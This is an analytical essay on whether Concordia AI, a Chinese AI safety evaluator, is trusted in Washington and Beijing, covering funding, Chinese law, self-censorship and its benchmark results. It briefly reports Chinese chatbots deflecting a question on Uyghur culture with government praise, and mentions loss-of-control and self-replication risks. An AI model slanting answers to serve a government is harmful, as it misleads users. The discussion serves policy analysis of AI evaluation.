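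Trust in an evaluator depends on the audience as well as on the evaluator itself. Singapore's IMDA is a government agency, yet both Chinese and American researchers attend meetings it helps run. Another organization might be careful, fair and free of outside funding, but US officials might still not rely on it because its office is in Beijing.

Ties that make an organization credible in one country can make it seem less neutral in the other. Concordia's seat on an official Chinese committee, for example, probably makes it more credible to Chinese companies but gives American officials a reason to doubt it.

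### Legal form and money

In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse called Concordia an "independent social enterprise". The term describes Concordia's purpose more than its legal form, since a social enterprise in mainland China may register as a company or as a nonprofit. A company has owners and can sell its services freely, while a nonprofit often needs a government body to sponsor its registration. Readers therefore can't tell much from the label alone about who could put pressure on Concordia.

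The clearest statement about government money comes from the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, which described Concordia as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". Concordia has since joined a working group of TC260, the national standards committee, and helped IMDA run the secretariat for an international exchange. Neither role shows that Concordia took public money, but the statement predates both, so it doesn't establish whether Concordia has government funding in 2026. It also doesn't identify which foundations, individuals or companies paid for the work.

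Consulting has long been part of Concordia's business. GovAI, a Western research organization Tse is affiliated with, calls his organization "Concordia Consulting" in its profile of him. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia helps leading AI companies develop safety frameworks and advises government bodies. DeepSeek is a confirmed paying client. Z.ai staff co-wrote the framework for open-weight models, but that doesn't show that Z.ai paid Concordia.

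An organization's advice to government bodies deserves as much attention as its fees from companies, because even an unpaid adviser usually wants officials to ask again and may soften criticism to make that more likely.

A dated list of an organization's funders and clients, with each one's rough share of its income, would be more informative than the word "independent". The list could still create distrust, because money from a Chinese ministry would worry US officials and money from an American foundation could worry Chinese officials. Depending on both sources might not reassure either government.

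The Safe AI Forum and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits, so they have no owners to enrich. Their donors can still have aims of their own, so the same list would be useful for these organizations too. The Future of Life Institute also takes a public position on AI policy. In 2023, it published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. The institute can still grade every company by the same criteria, but a company with a poor grade can dismiss the grade as coming from a campaigner. The Safe AI Forum helps organize dialogues and doesn't grade anyone, so its neutrality depends more on whom it invites and how participants agree on a joint statement.

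### Doubts in Washington

Concordia's staff in Beijing are subject to Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Rules issued in 2021 restrict sharing undisclosed software vulnerabilities with foreigners other than the maker of the affected product. If a model found such a vulnerability during a test, a Beijing evaluator might be unable to share the most important evidence with a Western laboratory. Concordia's Singapore office may make some work easier, but it doesn't protect employees in Beijing from these laws.

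Self-censorship is another, less visible problem. An evaluator's staff may avoid a subject without being ordered to if they know that raising it could lose them their jobs or their access to officials. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the technology and policy communities in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", more so than Silicon Valley and Washington. These ties help Concordia understand Chinese policy, but they also mean that offending an official could have wider consequences.

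Another concern is that bridging organizations make Chinese safety work look stronger, or more like Western work, than it is. Alex Colville of the China Media Project made this argument most fully in July 2025, writing that Western researchers and developers were imagining a convergence on safety. Colville's examples were Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written in his newsletter, Import AI, that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests were similar to Western ones.

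Colville's main evidence is a set of Chinese standards released in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. Colville therefore argued that the word "safety" in the pledge probably meant political security first.

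Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek recommended none and instead described the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programs but added similar praise for the government.

This is good evidence that Chinese rules on "safety" include political control that affects what users get, but weaker evidence that Chinese institutions care little about severe risks, because the same regulator can pursue both political control and the reduction of severe risks. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, the agency behind Colville's standards. The framework warned that future AI might replicate itself,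 acquire resources and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added preventing loss of control as a governance principle.

Colville's criticism applies to part of Concordia's work, because Concordia argues publicly that Chinese safety efforts are underrated. Tse made the same case in *Time* magazine under the headline "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." But Colville did not name Concordia, and he wrote before it launched its monitoring platform. He also thought scientists on both sides were right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks.

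That message can persuade people who can't easily check it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution told listeners that Tse's evidence showed something very different from the reckless Chinese race that many Westerners assume. The host also admitted never having been to China. Tse may well be right, but a listener in that position is relying on Concordia's choice of evidence.

### General distrust of China

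Much of the skepticism in Washington concerns the Chinese government rather than any bridging organization. For example, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

The history of official talks gives this view some support. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that China first responded with a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with export controls. Beijing agreed to talk after realizing that the world expected both countries to lead and that talking had little downside. A government that joins talks for those reasons may not change much at home. But this judgment is about Chinese diplomats and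 doesn't show that a test by Concordia is wrong.

Chinese experts who speak in the United States can themselves come under suspicion. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) criticizes a panel Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol that April. Two of the four panelists were Chinese: Zeng Yi, who leads a safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council. The report treats their appearance as part of a foreign influence campaign against American AI and calls for "filtering any foreign influence" out of the debate.

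The institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the argument. Its evidence about the two men is mainly their positions and their frequent appearances in Chinese state media. That evidence is a fair reason to tell an audience about Xue's government role, but it doesn't show that Beijing directed what either man said.

Concordia AI says Xue spoke at its Shanghai forum three months after the episode. A critic who regards Xue as an agent of influence could easily extend the charge to Concordia. Concordia's American visit in the autumn, which included a briefing at OpenAI, took place in the same political climate. Maxwell quoted no critics of the visit but noted that the United States and nine allies had just signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China.

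### Doubts in Beijing

Warnings about catastrophic AI can look quite different to people in China, especially when they come with proposals to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said this would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he supported keeping American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

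China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response to this essay, and the state-run Global Times said the essay was full of "containment provisions". Neither was responding to a bridging organization, and Beijing had an obvious reason to object to the chip restrictions whatever it thought of the risks. McGuire's combination of safety talks and maximum pressure would probably confirm the suspicion that safety is partly a bargaining tool.

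Chinese officials also rank the dangers differently. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI the day before the foreign ministry's response. He ranked threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The essay did not mention human extinction. AsiaOne reported that Chen also worried that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

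An organization that spends much of its time on loss of control could seem, in China, to be importing a foreign concern. That objection has been harder to make since Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Concordia can now present its work as serving a stated national aim. Xi's statement makes loss of control safer to discuss in China, but people in Washington may now be more inclined to see Concordia as part of the official Chinese effort.

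Contact with foreigners can carry risks. Advisers to the US Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026, the commission's first such trip in seven years. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that some leading Chinese technology companies would not meet them. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the refusal "itself a data point".

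A company's refusal to meet the commission is ambiguous, because the company could have legal reasons to refuse and still welcome a technical discussion. The commission reports to Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, and its members arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. The visitors did meet government officials and think tank experts, so Beijing had not cut off all contact. Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei had also contributed to the Singapore research agenda that year, alongside researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

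This suggests a role for private intermediaries, which can have conversations with companies that the companies would avoid having with an arm of Congress. They can do so only while the authorities tolerate it. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to AsiaOne, so Concordia's work for DeepSeek was within accepted limits. Anthropic has advocated placing evaluators permanently inside AI companies, which would go further than anything China has proposed.

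Skeptics in both capitals could object to Concordia's background. The objections below are possible interpretations of the facts, and officials have not made them.

| Fact about Concordia | Where it could cause distrust | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a TC260 working group | Washington | It is too close to the Chinese state |
| Tse once worked with BAAI, which is now on the US Entity List | Washington | Its founder has ties to a restricted institution |
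| It argues that Chinese safety work is underrated | Washington | It is an advocate for China |
| Tse advised OpenAI around 2019 and wrote the Chinese version of its charter | Beijing | Its founder has ties to an American competitor |
| It relies mostly on Western benchmarks | Beijing | It judges Chinese models by foreign standards |

### Testing the doubts against published results

Concordia's published results mostly suggest that it does not protect Chinese companies by making their models look safer than other evaluators find them. In its first platform report, GPT and Claude, both American, were the only model families with consistently low risk. They were also the only ones that consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, according to the summary *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Western tests have also found Claude models safer than DeepSeek's.

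Concordia AI's assessment for DeepSeek was unflattering too, although DeepSeek had paid for it. Concordia has also asked in its newsletter whether China can safely release its best models with open weights. The question is sensitive for Chinese developers because many of them depend on open releases to win users abroad.

These results are good evidence that Concordia does not simply favor Chinese companies, but much weaker evidence that it would publish something politically dangerous. Chinese leaders call for safer AI, so publishing a finding that a private company's model is easy to jailbreak fits official policy. Publishing a finding that embarrassed a ministry or the security services would be a far harder test.

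A skeptic in Beijing might ask whether Concordia's platform favors American models. Concordia applied the same benchmarks to both countries' models, and some results were unfavorable to American ones. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. The low risk ratings for GPT and Claude might partly reflect the use of mostly English tests, and a parallel set in Chinese would show whether the language matters.

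Evaluators can more easily give Chinese and American models the same tests than get the same access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, as ABC News noted, and neither publishes the weights of its leading models. Evaluators can therefore find hidden weaknesses more easily in open-weight Chinese models. Any resulting bias would probably favor the American companies, which is the opposite of what the U.S. government fears.

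### The subjects that are missing

None of the platform's five risk domains is devoted to censorship or surveillance. A model could refuse to discuss Taiwan's democracy, or help police track a minority, without clearly affecting its Risk Index.

Using the same tests for every model doesn't remove this problem, because the choice of tests can decide the ranking. Suppose Model X scores 80 out of 100 for safety in both cyber offense and biology, and Model Y scores 70 in both, so X leads by 10 points. If the evaluator adds a test of political openness, on which X scores 30 and Y scores 90, the averages become about 63 and 77, and Y leads.

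Concordia may have left out political content because it specializes in evaluating severe harm from highly capable models. Western frontier evaluations generally leave it out for the same reason, and an evaluator in London with the same specialty might have chosen the same domains.

The innocent explanation and self-censorship predict the same list of subjects, so the list alone can't settle which is correct. The tests within the domains Concordia does cover would be more revealing. Its manipulation tests, for example, could include state propaganda as well as scams and health misinformation. If they covered influence operations by foreign governments but never by China's, that would be a warning sign of self-censorship. Committing to a list of tests in advance would not reveal a subject the evaluator had decided to avoid from the start.

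Western users risk mistaking a narrow result for a broad one. A business that wants a model to summarize news about China needs to know whether the model is politically biased, even if it can't help hackers. A good result from Concordia shouldn't count as evidence for or against political bias.

An evaluator outside China could fill this gap instead of Concordia. It could put a larger set of political questions to Chinese and American models, in both languages, and publish the results alongside Concordia's. Such a test could show how the Chinese models' answers compare with the American ones, which Colville's trial couldn't do because it covered only three models, all of them Chinese. It also wouldn't require anyone in Beijing to put their name to the findings.
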